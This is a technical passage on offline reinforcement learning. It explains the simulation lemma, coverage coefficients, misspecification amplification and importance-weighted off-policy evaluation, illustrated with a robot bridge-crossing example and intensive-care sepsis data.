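The radius can be large. With ten states, four actions, a thousand episodes of twenty steps and a 5 per cent chance of failure, $L$ is about 24. The formula counts visits separately for each step of the episode. A pair with 1,000 visits gets a radius of 0.22, one with 58 visits gets 0.91, and one with twelve visits or fewer gets 2. Since no two distributions are more than 2 apart in $L_1$ distance, a radius of 2 rules out no model. Pairs that the log never visits also get a radius of 2, so the log sets no limit on the model's error there, even if the model passes at every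 other pair.

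## Coverage conditions and whether the log reaches the model's errors

A small prediction error on the log is evidence of accuracy only for the situations the log contains, weighted by how often they occur. In the bridge example, drivers cross in 2 per cent of episodes, and a tester may want to know how far to trust the model for a policy that crosses every time. That depends on how one-step errors add up to an error in value, and on how many records come from situations where the model is wrong.

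### From one-step errors to errors in value

The *simulation lemma* connects the two kinds of error. Take a policy $\pi$, a model $P$ and the true dynamics $P^\star$. At each step, swap the true next state for the model's next state, and note how much this changes the future reward that the model expects. The average of these changes over the places where the policy really goes gives the error in value:

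$$V_P^{\pi}-V_{P^\star}^{\pi}=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a)}V_P^{\pi}(s')-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P^\star(\cdot\mid s,a)}V_P^{\pi}(s')\Big].$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $d^{\pi}$ is the policy's occupancy in the true environment, with later steps counted for less. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) derives this by writing the value gap at one state in terms of the gap at the next state, and repeating. The difference in the brackets is at most the range of the value function times the total variation distance between the two next-state distributions. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this gives

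$$\big|V_P^{\pi}-V_{P^\star}^{\pi}\big|\le\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi}}\big[\mathrm{TV}(P,P^\star)\big].$$

On the bridge, a model with a slip probability of 0.10 is at a distance of 0.08 from the true probability, 0.02. A slip is worth 110 units less than a safe crossing, so the model underestimates the value of crossing by 8.8 (it predicts −1, and the true value is 7.8). The average error per trip is 0.18 for a policy that crosses on one trip in fifty and zero for the cautious robot.

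The older form of the lemma uses the largest one-step error over all states. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace it to Kearns and Singh's work on exploration and derive the tightest possible version. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an $L_1$ error of 0.02 in every state, the original bound allows a value error of 99, although no policy can have a value above 100. The improved bound is 49.7, and the values of two simple environments differ by that amount. In one, the agent collects a reward of 1 at every step forever, while in the other it has a 1 per cent chance at every step of ending up in a state with no reward.

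A log rarely supports any statement about the largest error over all states, so the average form is more useful for testing. But that average is taken over $d^{\pi}$, whereas the log gives averages over its own distribution of states and actions, $\rho$.

### Density ratios

Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give the standard conversion. For any non-negative quantity $\xi$ that depends on the state and action,

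$$\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi}}[\xi]\;\le\;\max_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{\rho(s,a)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\rho}[\xi].$$

The factor in front is the *density ratio*, the simplest concentrability coefficient. It is infinite if the policy reaches anything the log never contains.

If each episode is treated as one choice between the bridge and the long way, the policy that always crosses the bridge has a density ratio of 1/0.02, or 50. The model's average error on the log is 0.02 × 0.08 = 0.0016. Multiplying that by 50 gives 0.08, the actual error for the crossing policy. A tester who knew only that the average error on the log was below 0.01 could conclude only that the error on the bridge was below 0.5.

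Early guarantees for offline learning required the ratio to be small for all policies at once. Jiang and Xie show how demanding this can be with a simple example in which every action leads to a new state, so the possible histories form a tree. With two actions and twenty steps, there are about a million paths, each of which is a policy. The log's frequencies add up to 1, so at least one path has a frequency of a millionth or less, and the coefficient is at least a million for any log. Some kinds of structure in the dynamics keep the coefficient from growing this large, but in general nobody can collect a log that covers every policy.

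A weaker condition requires a small ratio for just one *comparator policy*, a policy that the learner is meant to match. If the comparator is the long way, the ratio is 1/0.98, or about 1.02. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that for problems with finitely many states and no further structure, a finite ratio for the optimal policy is necessary and sufficient for learning that policy offline. The required number of samples grows in proportion to the ratio. If the ratio is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the logging policy.

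### Coverage that comes from the model class

Density ratios ignore any relationship between state-action pairs. In most model classes, however, predictions at different pairs are related, so data logged at one pair is also evidence about others.

Suppose the model describes each state and action by a vector of features $\phi(s,a)$, and its predictions are linear in these features. The *relative condition number* compares how strongly the comparator and the log exercise each direction in feature space:

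$$\max_{x}\ \frac{x^{\top}\,\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi}}[\phi\phi^{\top}]\,x}{x^{\top}\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho}[\phi\phi^{\top}]\,x}.$$

For example, suppose the slip probability is a straight-line function of speed, with features $(1,\text{speed})$, and half of the logged crossings are at 2 km/h and half at 4. A comparator that crosses at 3 km/h has an infinite density ratio, because the log contains no crossings at that speed. Its relative condition number is 1, because any straight line that fits at 2 and 4 also fits at 3. For a comparator that crosses at 6 km/h, the relative condition number is 10, because small errors in the fitted line grow as it is extended beyond the logged speeds. If the tyres lose their grip at 5 km/h, the true relationship is not a straight line and the figure of 10 is meaningless.

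Jiang and Xie also describe a weaker requirement, that the log cover only the comparator's average feature vector. A comparator that alternates between 1 and 5 km/h has an average speed of 3, so the coefficient for this requirement is 1, while the relative condition number is 4. The weaker requirement is enough for estimating the policy's value because errors at the two speeds can cancel, but a tester looking for the model's errors doesn't want them to cancel.

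Uehara and Sun define a coefficient that works for any class of models. For a comparator $\pi$ and a class $\mathcal{M}$, it is

$$C^{\dagger}_{\pi}=\sup_{P\in\mathcal{M}}\ \frac{\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi}}\big[\mathrm{TV}(P,P^\star)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\rho}\big[\mathrm{TV}(P,P^\star)^2\big]}.$$

The numerator is the model's squared error where the comparator goes, and the denominator is its squared error on the log. A model with a large numerator and a small denominator is a problem because it is badly wrong about the comparator, and this is hard to detect from the log. The coefficient is the largest value of this ratio over the models in the class, so it measures how hard to detect such errors can be. It never exceeds the density ratio, by the same conversion as before, and equals it if the class contains every possible set of transition probabilities for finitely many states.

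Suppose the bridge example also has a ramp on the long way, and half of all logged episodes use the ramp. The model class assumes that the ramp and the bridge have the same slip probability, so any model that is wrong by $\delta$ on the bridge is also wrong by $\delta$ on the ramp. For the policy that always crosses, the numerator is $\delta^2$ and the denominator is $(0.02+0.50)\,\delta^2$, so the coefficient is 1/0.52, or about 1.9. Even if the log contained no crossings, the coefficient would be only 2.

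This low figure depends on the assumption about the ramp. If the ramp's true slip probability is 0.10 and the bridge's is 0.02, the model that predicts 0.10 for both is exactly right on the ramp and wrong by 0.08 on the bridge. Its error ratio is 0.0064 / (0.02 × 0.0064), which is 50 again.

The difference affects how long a test has to run. The bet needed about 58 crossings to refute the robot's models. If ramp and bridge were equivalent, 52 per cent of episodes would supply a usable record, so about 112 episodes would be enough. A tester who accepted the equivalence and stopped there would have seen about 56 trips over the ramp, all consistent with the model, and about two crossings of the bridge. Pooled, these records would look like strong support for a bridge prediction that is five times too high. Counting the bridge records separately would reveal the error, but would take about 2,900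 episodes.

### Coverage for learning and coverage for testing

Uehara and Sun's main guarantee shows what a pessimistic agent needs from its data. Suppose the true dynamics are in the class. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy $\hat\pi$ that their method picks satisfies, for every comparator $\pi$,

$$V_{P^\star}^{\pi}-V_{P^\star}^{\hat\pi}\ \le\ \frac{c_1}{(1-\gamma)^{2}}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\dagger}_{\pi}\,\ln(c_2|\mathcal{M}|/\delta)}{n}},$$

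where $n$ is the number of logged transitions, $|\mathcal{M}|$ is the number of models in the class and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. A comparator with a coefficient of 50 needs fifty times as many records as one with a coefficient of 1 for the same precision.

The bound does not include the coefficient of the chosen policy. The argument for this uses $\hat V^{\pi}$, the policy's value under the worst model in the uncertainty set.

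1. Because the set contains the truth, $\hat V^{\hat\pi}$ is no higher than the true value of $\hat\pi$.
2. Because the agent picked the policy with the highest worst-case value, $\hat V^{\pi}$ is no higher than $\hat V^{\hat\pi}$.
3. So the true value of $\hat\pi$ is at least $\hat V^{\pi}$, and the agent falls short of the comparator by at most $V_{P^\star}^{\pi}-\hat V^{\pi}$, the amount by which it underestimates the comparator.

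The simulation lemma and the coverage of the comparator then limit that amount. The agent needs only records of the long way to do nearly as well as it would by taking the long way.

Testing what the agent avoids has the opposite requirement. If every trip in the log goes the long way, the density ratio is 1 for the long way, which is the best possible value, and infinite for the bridge. This log is ideal for training a cautious robot, but it can't be used to find out whether the caution is justified unless the model class links the bridge to something in the log. An engineer who checks coverage for the policy the robot will run will get a good result and may see no reason to look for other data.

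A tester also cannot insist on coverage of everything the agent avoids, because that would mean covering a million paths, as in the tree example. It is more practical to list a few policies that someone might plausibly want to run later, such as crossing at normal speed or with a heavy load, and work out the log's coverage of each.

The guarantee also fails when the truth is outside the class. In one variant, every model puts the slip probability between 0.01 and 0.03, but the truth is 0.20. If the comparator is the long way, its coverage is nearly perfect and the robot correctly estimates its value at 5, so by the argument above the robot should get at least 5. Instead it crosses the bridge, because crossing is worth 6.7 even under the worst model in the set, and it gets −12 on average, a shortfall of 17. The first step of the argument fails because that worst-case value is far above the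 true value of crossing. Good coverage of the comparator did not prevent this, but records of the bridge could have exposed the error.

### Bounds for a class that does not contain the truth

Ross and Bagnell prove a bound that does not assume that the class contains the true dynamics. It applies to an ordinary planner, which fits one model to the log and trusts it. They count costs instead of rewards, so lower is better. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of a policy in the real environment. For any comparator $\pi'$, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

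$$J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ J(\pi')+\epsilon_{\mathrm{oc}}+\frac{c^{\hat\pi}+c^{\pi'}}{2}\,H\,\epsilon_{\mathrm{prd}}.$$

The term $\epsilon_{\mathrm{oc}}$ measures how far the planner falls short of the comparator inside its model, and $\epsilon_{\mathrm{prd}}$ is the model's average $L_1$ error on the log. $H$ converts one-step errors into costs. The factors $c^{\hat\pi}$ and $c^{\pi'}$ are the density ratios of the learned policy and the comparator.

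The comparator's factor is unavoidable, since nobody can expect to match a policy that mostly visits regions where the log has almost no records. Ross and Bagnell regard the learned policy's factor as the main weakness of fitting a model to a fixed log. Where records are scarce, the model may greatly underestimate costs, and a planner that minimizes cost will steer toward those regions. Pessimism removes the learned policy's factor from Uehara and Sun's bound, but only by relying on realizability.

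The optimistic variant of the bridge shows how the terms combine. The best-fitting model in the class has a slip probability of 0.03, against a true value of 0.20. Its $L_1$ error on the bridge is 0.34, and its average error on the log is 0.02 × 0.34 = 0.0068. The learned policy crosses, with a density ratio of 50, and the comparator takes the long way, with a ratio of 1.02. For a single decision with a range of 110, $H$ is 110, and the last term comes to about 19.1. The actual loss is 17, so the bound is close to the truth here. (Ross and Bagnell construct cases in which it holds with equality.)

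A longer log would not help, because all of this is modelling error. Even with a million episodes, the best fit would still be 0.03, the limit of the class, and the term would still be 19.1.

A log with more crossings wouldn't repair the model either, but it would make the problem easier to see. If drivers crossed in half of all episodes, the average training error on the log would rise from 0.0068, which looks like a good fit, to 0.17, which is hard to overlook. The density ratio for crossing would fall from 50 to 2, so the error in the value of crossing, which is the product of the ratio and the average error, would stay the same.

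Ross and Bagnell's remedy is to keep collecting data with each newly learned policy and refit the model to everything gathered so far. This eliminates the factor $c^{\hat\pi}$, and they confirmed the advantage in simulated helicopter control. But the method guarantees a good policy only if some model in the class fits all the collected data well. No model does in the optimistic variant, where the best fit stays at 0.03 however many slips the robot records. The robot therefore keeps crossing, though the rising error on its data would show that the class is too narrow. A robot that wrongly avoids the bridge would only collect more records of the long way. Their method also draws half the data from a separate exploration distribution, which could be a human expert's policy. They keep this proportion fixed because a model that fits the learner's own data well and the exploration data badly could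 otherwise have the lowest average error. The same could happen if someone added a few hundred records from other drivers to a million of the robot's own.

Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, show that fitting by average error can select a bad model even when the class contains a decent one. Their results are for regression, which includes predicting slip probabilities. Suppose one model is wrong by 0.05 everywhere, and another is wrong by 0.35 on the bridge and exactly right elsewhere. The first has an average squared error of 0.0025. If 2 per cent of records are crossings, the second has an average squared error of 0.02 × 0.1225 = 0.00245, so least squares selects it, however long the log is. In general, the squared error under the new policy can be as large as the decent model's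 squared error multiplied by the density ratio. Amortila and colleagues call this *misspecification amplification*.

They also propose avoiding the amplification by comparing each pair of models' squared errors only on the records where their predictions differ by more than a threshold. In the example, a threshold of 0.15 leaves only the bridge records, on which the first model has a much lower error. The remaining error no longer grows with the density ratio, although having few crossings still makes estimates less precise. The method requires some model in the class to be roughly right everywhere. If the models in the class are at best roughly right on average over the log, no method that selects one of them can avoid the amplification.

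This result also affects which coefficient to use. Amortila and colleagues apply their method to learning value functions, where they show that a small density ratio is enough to prevent amplification. Earlier lower bounds imply that a small coefficient is not enough if it is computed from the errors of the functions in the class. Uehara and Sun's coefficient is similar, but uses the errors of models. Under misspecification, coverage by the logged data is more reliable than coverage that depends on the structure of the class.

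*Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (2026) credits Maran and Szepesvári with showing in 2025 that the Lebesgue constant exactly governs amplification in least squares. This constant measures how much fitting within a class can magnify the largest error of the best available approximation. The 2026 paper proves that amplification grows only logarithmically for certain classes of smooth functions, compared with a square root in the general worst case. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) bounds the loss of a model-based agent by an expression with two parts, one that shrinks as the log grows and one for misspecification that remains even with unlimited data. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026), a survey of such results, describes offline learning under misspecification as poorly understood and lists as an open problem how the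 errors from a wrong class, a finite sample and poor coverage trade off.

### Checking coverage from the data

A tester can easily compute these coefficients for a single choice, because the density ratio is the inverse of the share of logged episodes that cross the bridge. Over many steps it is harder, because the occupancy $d^{\pi}$ depends on where the policy goes under the true dynamics, which the tester does not know. Jiang and Xie therefore call the coefficient "generally inaccessible". A tester needs it to interpret a pass, although pessimistic learning works without it because the agent uses the worst model that fits.

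A partial solution is to use the model's own predictions. The simulation lemma is symmetric, so it also holds when the one-step errors are averaged over the state-action pairs the policy visits in the model. The tester can find these pairs by simulation and compare them with the log. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) defines coefficients that use occupancies of this kind, then averages over the agent's beliefs about which model is correct. The average is never larger than the corresponding worst case over models. This is a doubtful gain for finding misspecification, because a model the agent considers impossible has no weight in the average, even if it is correct.

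Uehara and Sun's coefficient contains the true dynamics explicitly. A tester can substitute each candidate model for the true dynamics in turn and search for two candidates that match on the log but differ on the crossing policy. The search returns 1.9 when the ramp and the bridge are tied together and 50 when they are not. A jump of that size means that the apparent coverage came from the assumption tying them together and not from the records, so the tester should ask for more crossings before believing the model.

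Steier recommends estimating density ratios or *leverage scores* before deploying a policy, and refusing to deploy it when coverage is poor. A leverage score measures how unusual a feature vector is compared with those in the log. In the speed example, the leverage scores are the values of 1 at 3 km/h and 10 at 6 km/h, apart from a small correction for stability. Steier also warns that applying guarantees for linear models to arbitrary neural network features can produce false confidence. Leverage scores can mislead in the same way when they are computed from poor features.

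### Overlap with many recorded features

A real robot records far more than its position. Each additional sensor makes the recorded state more likely to be complete, which every test of the model depends on, but also makes coverage harder to achieve. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) analyses this conflict for studies that compare treated and untreated people. These studies need *overlap*, meaning that people with any given characteristics have some chance of being in either group. Strict overlap keeps that chance above a fixed minimum, which is equivalent to bounding the density ratio between the groups from above and away from zero.

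Small differences in individual features can multiply into a large density ratio. Suppose the robot records independent yes-or-no features, each of which is "yes" half the time in the log and 60 per cent of the time under the policy of interest. The largest density ratio for one feature is 1.2. With 22 features it is $1.2^{22}$, or about 55, which is already larger than in the bridge example. With 100 features it is about 83 million.

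D'Amour and colleagues prove a general version. Their argument implies that if the density ratio between a log and a policy is at most 50, the means of $p$ uncorrelated features differ by at most $7/\sqrt{p}$ standard deviations on average. This limit is 0.7 with 100 features and 0.07 with 10,000. With many such features, even a density ratio of 50 therefore forces the two sets of data to have nearly the same mean in almost every feature. The limit is much looser when the features are strongly correlated, for instance when a few hidden factors drive them all. Neighbouring pixels in a camera image are strongly correlated, so treating each pixel value as an uncorrelated feature overstates the problem for images.

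Their analysis also suggests checking coverage by training a classifier to tell the policy's records from the log's. If the two sets overlap well, no classifier can do this reliably. With equal numbers of records from each and a density ratio of at most 50, the best possible accuracy is 99 per cent. In the bridge example, a classifier that guesses "crossing policy" whenever it sees a crossing reaches this limit, because it is right every time for the crossing policy and 98 per cent of the time for the log. Higher accuracy on fresh data would be evidence that the ratio exceeds 50. Low accuracy is weaker evidence of good coverage, since a better classifier might succeed. If the policy has never run, its records have to come from a simulator, and any errors in the simulator also affect the check.

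Statisticians often respond to poor overlap by *trimming*, which means dropping the records in regions where one of the groups is rare. D'Amour and colleagues show that this can remove most of the data. If the best classifier can identify a record's group with 99 per cent accuracy, and the analyst keeps only records with at least a 10 per cent chance of belonging to each group, at most a tenth of the records can remain. The result then applies only to the remaining region. This defeats the purpose of testing the model in a region that the logging policy avoids, because trimming drops the records from that region first.

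The alternative is to assume that most features are irrelevant to the prediction. If slipping depends only on the surface, the speed and the load, the log needs to cover only combinations of those three. Uehara and Sun prove a guarantee of this type for *factored* models, in which each part of the next state depends on only a few parts of the current one. The coefficient is then the largest density ratio for any one factor. If each of the 22 features above evolved on its own, and the policies chose their actions alike, the coefficient would be 1.2 instead of 55. But the assumption can hide an error in the same way as the ramp did. If a heavy load causes slips only on wet boards, and a model class treats load and wetness as separate influences, a log with many of each will appear to cover the problem even if no driver ever took a heavy load across wet boards.

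## Importance weighting and its variance

An *importance weight* multiplies each logged record so that averages over the log become averages for another policy. A tester can use these weights to estimate how much the robot's model error about the bridge would matter to a policy that crosses more often than the drivers did. The error averages only 0.18 per trip in the log, but 8.8 for a policy that always crosses. Testing whether the model is wrong about the bridge doesn't require weights, because each logged crossing is fair evidence regardless of who chose it.

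### Weights for a single decision

Let $\beta(a\mid s)$ be the probability that the logging policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\pi$ be the *target policy*, the one the tester wants to know about. The weight of a record is

$$w(s,a)=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)}.$$

Take any quantity $f$ that depends on the state, the action and what happens next. Its weighted average under the logging policy is

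$$\sum_{s,a}\mu(s)\,\beta(a\mid s)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)}\,\mathbb{E}[f\mid s,a]=\sum_{s,a}\mu(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,\mathbb{E}[f\mid s,a],$$

which is the average of $f$ under the target policy. The weighted estimate is therefore unbiased, provided that $\beta$ is never zero where $\pi$ is positive. Agarwal, Basu and colleagues (2017), in *Effective Evaluation Using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers*, say that the logging policy then has *support* for the target policy. (Actions whose payoff is zero are exempt, because they add nothing to the sum.)

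If $f$ is the reward, the weighted average estimates the target policy's true value without using a model, and the tester can compare this estimate with the value the model predicts. If $f$ is the model's error on one step, the weighted average estimates the model's average one-step error under the target policy.

Drivers cross in 2 per cent of episodes, so for the policy that always crosses, a logged crossing gets a weight of 50, the same as the density ratio, and a trip by the long way gets zero. The precision of the estimate depends on the *second moment* of the weights, the average of their squares, which is 0.02 × 50² = 50. Dividing the number of episodes by the second moment gives the effective sample size, so 10,000 episodes are worth about 200 episodes of the target policy. With an actual log, the usual formula is

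$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

as in Sun and Tang (2025), *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*. With 200 crossings in the log, this also gives 200.

If 4 of those 200 crossings end in a slip, the weighted estimate of the value of crossing is 7.8, with a standard error of about 1.2. The robot's most favourable model predicts −1, so the log clearly shows that the model is wrong, and roughly by how much. It is less conclusive about whether the robot should cross. The estimate is more than two standard errors above the long way's 5, but it is based on only four slips, and the exact 95 per cent interval for the slip probability, about 0.005 to 0.050, includes the break-even probability.

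### Weights for whole trajectories

A policy that makes many decisions needs a weight for the whole trajectory. Dividing the trajectory's probability under the target policy by its probability under the logging policy cancels the dynamics factors, which are the same for both, leaving

$$W=\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\beta(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

for a trajectory of $H$ steps. The estimate is again unbiased, and the tester still needs no model of the environment.

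The problem with importance weighting is its variance, which can grow exponentially with the length of the trajectory. If the second moment of the weight for one step is $m$ in every state, the second moment for a trajectory of $H$ steps is $m^H$. Suppose the logging policy picks between two actions with a coin toss, and the target policy always takes the same one. Each matching step doubles the weight, and any mismatch sets it to zero. After 20 steps the second moment is $2^{20}$, about a million, because only about one trajectory in a million matches at every step. A log of 10,000 episodes has about a 1 per cent chance of containing such a trajectory.

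When the policies are much more alike, the same problem appears over longer episodes. If the target policy takes one of the two actions 66 per cent of the time, the importance weight has a second moment of 1.1 per step. Over 20 steps this compounds to about 6.7, so 10,000 episodes give an effective sample size of nearly 1,500. Over 100 steps it compounds to about 13,800, and the effective sample size falls below one.

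Weighting each step's reward or prediction error only by the decisions made up to that step reduces the variance somewhat, since later decisions cannot affect that reward or error. The weights are more stable early in a trajectory, but at the hundredth step they are as unstable as before.

### How many episodes are enough

The second moment can exaggerate the amount of data required. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that the necessary and sufficient number of samples is roughly

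$$\exp\big(\mathrm{KL}(\text{target},\,\text{log})\big),$$

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average logarithm of the weight under the target distribution. Their result holds when that logarithm does not vary much around its average, and it also applies when the analyst divides by the sum of the weights.

One of their examples compares two binomial distributions with 100 trials and success probabilities of 0.5 and 0.7. This matches 100 steps with two possible actions, where the logging policy takes the first action half the time and the target policy takes it 70 per cent of the time. The second moment of the weight is about 2.8 million. The divergence is 8.2, and its exponential is about 3,700. But the logarithm of the weight has a standard deviation of nearly 4, so the number of samples needed could easily be dozens of times higher than 3,700.

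Chatterjee and Diaconis use the same example to show that the estimated variance is a poor guide to whether the log is large enough. They estimated the average weight, which is known to be 1, from samples of up to a million. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small even where the actual error was large. The trajectories with the largest weights are rare in the log, and any that are missing from it affect neither the estimate nor its estimated variance. They also prove that for any tolerance there is a single sample size at which the estimated variance will probably be below that tolerance, whatever the two distributions are. They suggest checking instead that the largest weight's expected share of the total weight is below a threshold such as 0.01.

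When the tester is estimating the probability of a rare event, the precision of the estimate depends on how often the event appears in the log. In 10,000 episodes with 200 crossings and a true slip probability of 0.02, the expected number of slips is 4, and there is a 2 per cent chance of none. In 1,000 episodes the expected number is 0.4, and two logs in three contain no slips. For a log with no slips, the weighted estimate of the slip probability is zero, and so is its estimated variance.

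Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, turn an earlier result of Chatterjee and Diaconis into an exact condition. Divide the weight of a record by the probability of the event under the target policy. The estimate converges, in relative terms, exactly when this ratio is small compared with the number of records, for a typical occurrence of the event under the target policy. For a slip on the bridge the ratio is 50/0.02, so the log needs many more than 2,500 episodes. Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, derives necessary sample sizes from several measures of distance between the two distributions. The Kullback–Leibler and chi-square divergences give sharper limits than total variation distance. (The chi-square divergence is the second moment of the weights minus 1.)

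### What the remedies cost

*Clipping* caps the weights, which lowers the variance but introduces bias. This bias is a problem when testing a model's errors, because the largest weights belong to the places the logging policy rarely visited, and the cap removes much of the evidence about them. Suppose the target policy crosses on half of its trips. Logged crossings get a weight of 25 and other trips about 0.51, so 10,000 episodes have an effective sample size of about 780. The model's error for this policy is 4.4 per trip. If the tester caps the weights at 5 and then divides by their sum, the effective sample size rises to about 4,800, so the reported precision improves, but the estimated error falls to about 1.5.

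*Self-normalisation* divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records, which keeps the estimate within the range of the observed outcomes. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) used hospital records to estimate the value of treatment policies. Its unnormalised estimates were wrong by many orders of magnitude, though the true values had to lie between −100 and 100. On the bridge, self-normalisation reduces the standard error from 1.22 to 1.09. It also introduces some bias, and if only one logged trajectory matches the target policy, the estimate is that trajectory's outcome.

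*Doubly robust* estimates begin with a model's prediction and use the weighted log to correct it:

$$\hat V=\hat q(\pi)+\frac1n\sum_i w_i\,\big(r_i-\hat q(a_i)\big).$$

Here $\hat q(a)$ is the predicted reward for an action, and $\hat q(\pi)$ is its average under the target policy. The formula is for a single decision in one state. The estimate is right on average if either the predictions or the weights are right. The correction term is an estimate of the model's error. For the always-crossing policy, the robot's model gives −1 and the correction averages +8.8. A good model also reduces the variance. The standard error on the bridge is 1.09 with correct predictions and 1.25 with the robot's wrong model, which is slightly worse than the 1.22 from weighting alone.

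Taufiq (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*, points out that doubly robust estimates still have high variance when the two policies differ greatly, because the correction uses the same weights. Taufiq also describes a variant that drops the correction and relies on the model wherever the weights are large. This makes sense for someone who trusts the model, but a tester would be relying on the model where it needs testing.

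Weighting state-action pairs instead of trajectories, using the density ratio $d^{\pi}(s,a)/\rho(s,a)$, also avoids the growth in variance with trajectory length. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the gain with states arranged in a circle and two actions, one clockwise and one anticlockwise. Suppose the logging policy moves clockwise 80 per cent of the time and the target policy moves anticlockwise 80 per cent of the time. The ratio of action probabilities at each step has a second moment of 3.25. A trajectory's weight is the product of these ratios, so its second moment is about 17 billion after 20 steps. But in the long run both policies visit every state equally often, so the weight of a state-action pair is the ratio of action probabilities alone, and its second moment stays at 3.25 however long the trajectories are.

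Symmetry gives the ratio of state frequencies in this example, but the ratio is normally unknown. For long-run averages, the correct ratio at a state equals the average, over logged transitions into that state, of the previous state's ratio times the weight of the action taken in that previous state. A log rarely contains several transitions into the same state, so nobody can check this condition state by state. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* instead searches for the ratio that minimises the worst violation of the condition over a class of test functions. Such *minimax* problems can be hard to solve, according to *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments* (2023), although the inner maximisation disappears for certain linear and kernel-based classes.

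This approach avoids exploding variance but can be biased, because the class of candidate ratios or test functions may be too small. It also needs the recorded state to be complete, whereas trajectory weights do not if the logging probabilities are correct. Nor can it make up for thin coverage. The second moment of these weights can be as large as the simplest concentrability coefficient, and it is still 50 for the always-crossing policy.

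### When the log has no support

Suppose the drivers were ordered to keep off the bridge, so none of the 10,000 logged episodes includes a crossing. The target policy crosses on half of its trips. Every record is a trip by the long way with a value of 5 and a weight of 0.5. The self-normalised estimate of the target policy's value is therefore 5, with an estimated variance of zero and an effective sample size of 10,000, whatever the true slip probability is. The correct value is 6.4 if that probability is 0.02 and −3.5 if it is 0.20.

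A doubly robust estimate is no better, because the log contains nothing to correct the model's prediction for the bridge. The estimate therefore equals the value predicted by the model under test, again with zero variance.

The average weight gives some warning, since it should be close to 1 but here is 0.5, because half of the target policy's trips have no counterpart in the log. A tester should compute this average before self-normalising, which forces it to 1. A low average does not show whether the logging policy never takes the missing actions or takes them only rarely. Chatterjee and Diaconis give a counterexample to their own largest-weight check that works the same way. The log draws uniformly from a huge number of outcomes, while the target puts just over half its probability on one of them. Until the log includes that outcome, all the weights are 1/2, so no single weight stands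 out and the largest-weight check detects no problem.

### Logs without action probabilities

Logs of human drivers contain no action probabilities, so the tester has to estimate $\beta$ from the records. On the bridge this is harmless, because using the observed share of crossings as the estimate gives the same result as self-normalisation, and so a slightly smaller standard error than using the true probability. But over many steps the estimation errors multiply. If an estimate makes each logged action seem 10 per cent less likely than it was, a 20-step trajectory gets a weight about eight times too large. Self-normalisation cancels this error if it affects every trajectory equally, but the estimates are typically worse in unusual situations.

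*Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Logging Policies* (Kallus, Saito and Uehara, 2020) shows that, in large samples, a doubly robust estimate can be as precise with estimated logging probabilities as with known ones, provided the estimates improve fast enough as the data grows. Estimating the probabilities does not create support where there was none. For example, a smooth classifier may assign a driver a 1 per cent chance of crossing even if the driver would never have crossed.

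### Effective sample sizes in sepsis data

Little data may remain after weighting. Gottesman and colleagues used records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Every four hours, a policy had to choose among 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers trained a policy on 80 per cent of the patients and evaluated it on the other 3,855. The policy recommended a single treatment at each step, so a patient had a non-zero weight only if the doctors' choices matched it every time, which was true of 25 patients on average.

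Those 25 were also unusual. They stayed for 3.7 four-hour periods on average, compared with 13 for all patients, because a short stay has fewer chances of a mismatch. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action in each state matched only 167 patients, who stayed for an average of 6 periods. (These figures count patients with non-zero weights. The formula for effective sample size gives lower values when the weights are unequal.)

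One weighted estimate ranked a policy of never treating anyone above all the others. Only patients who received neither treatment counted towards that estimate, and they were less ill to begin with. A doubly robust estimate favoured the learned policy, but it was too optimistic because it used a model whose predictions implied that no patients would die. Without the model, the learned policy's apparent advantage disappeared.

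More data is available for testing a dynamics model than these numbers suggest. The 3,855 test patients contributed roughly 50,000 four-hour transitions, and the tester can check one-step predictions against all of them without weights. The figure of 25 applies to claims about what would happen to patients under the learned policy from admission to discharge.

Sun and Tang repeated this kind of analysis on 18,377 stays, with 15 per cent of them in the test set, and varied the length of a time step. To limit extreme weights, they capped and self-normalised them, and made each policy choose at random according to the doctors' estimated habits 10 per cent of the time. Effective sample sizes on the test set still ranged from about 2 to 431. They were smaller with shorter steps, because shorter steps mean more decisions and so more chances to differ from the doctors. For one family of policies,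 they were between 26 and 50 with one-hour steps and between 306 and 341 with eight-hour steps.

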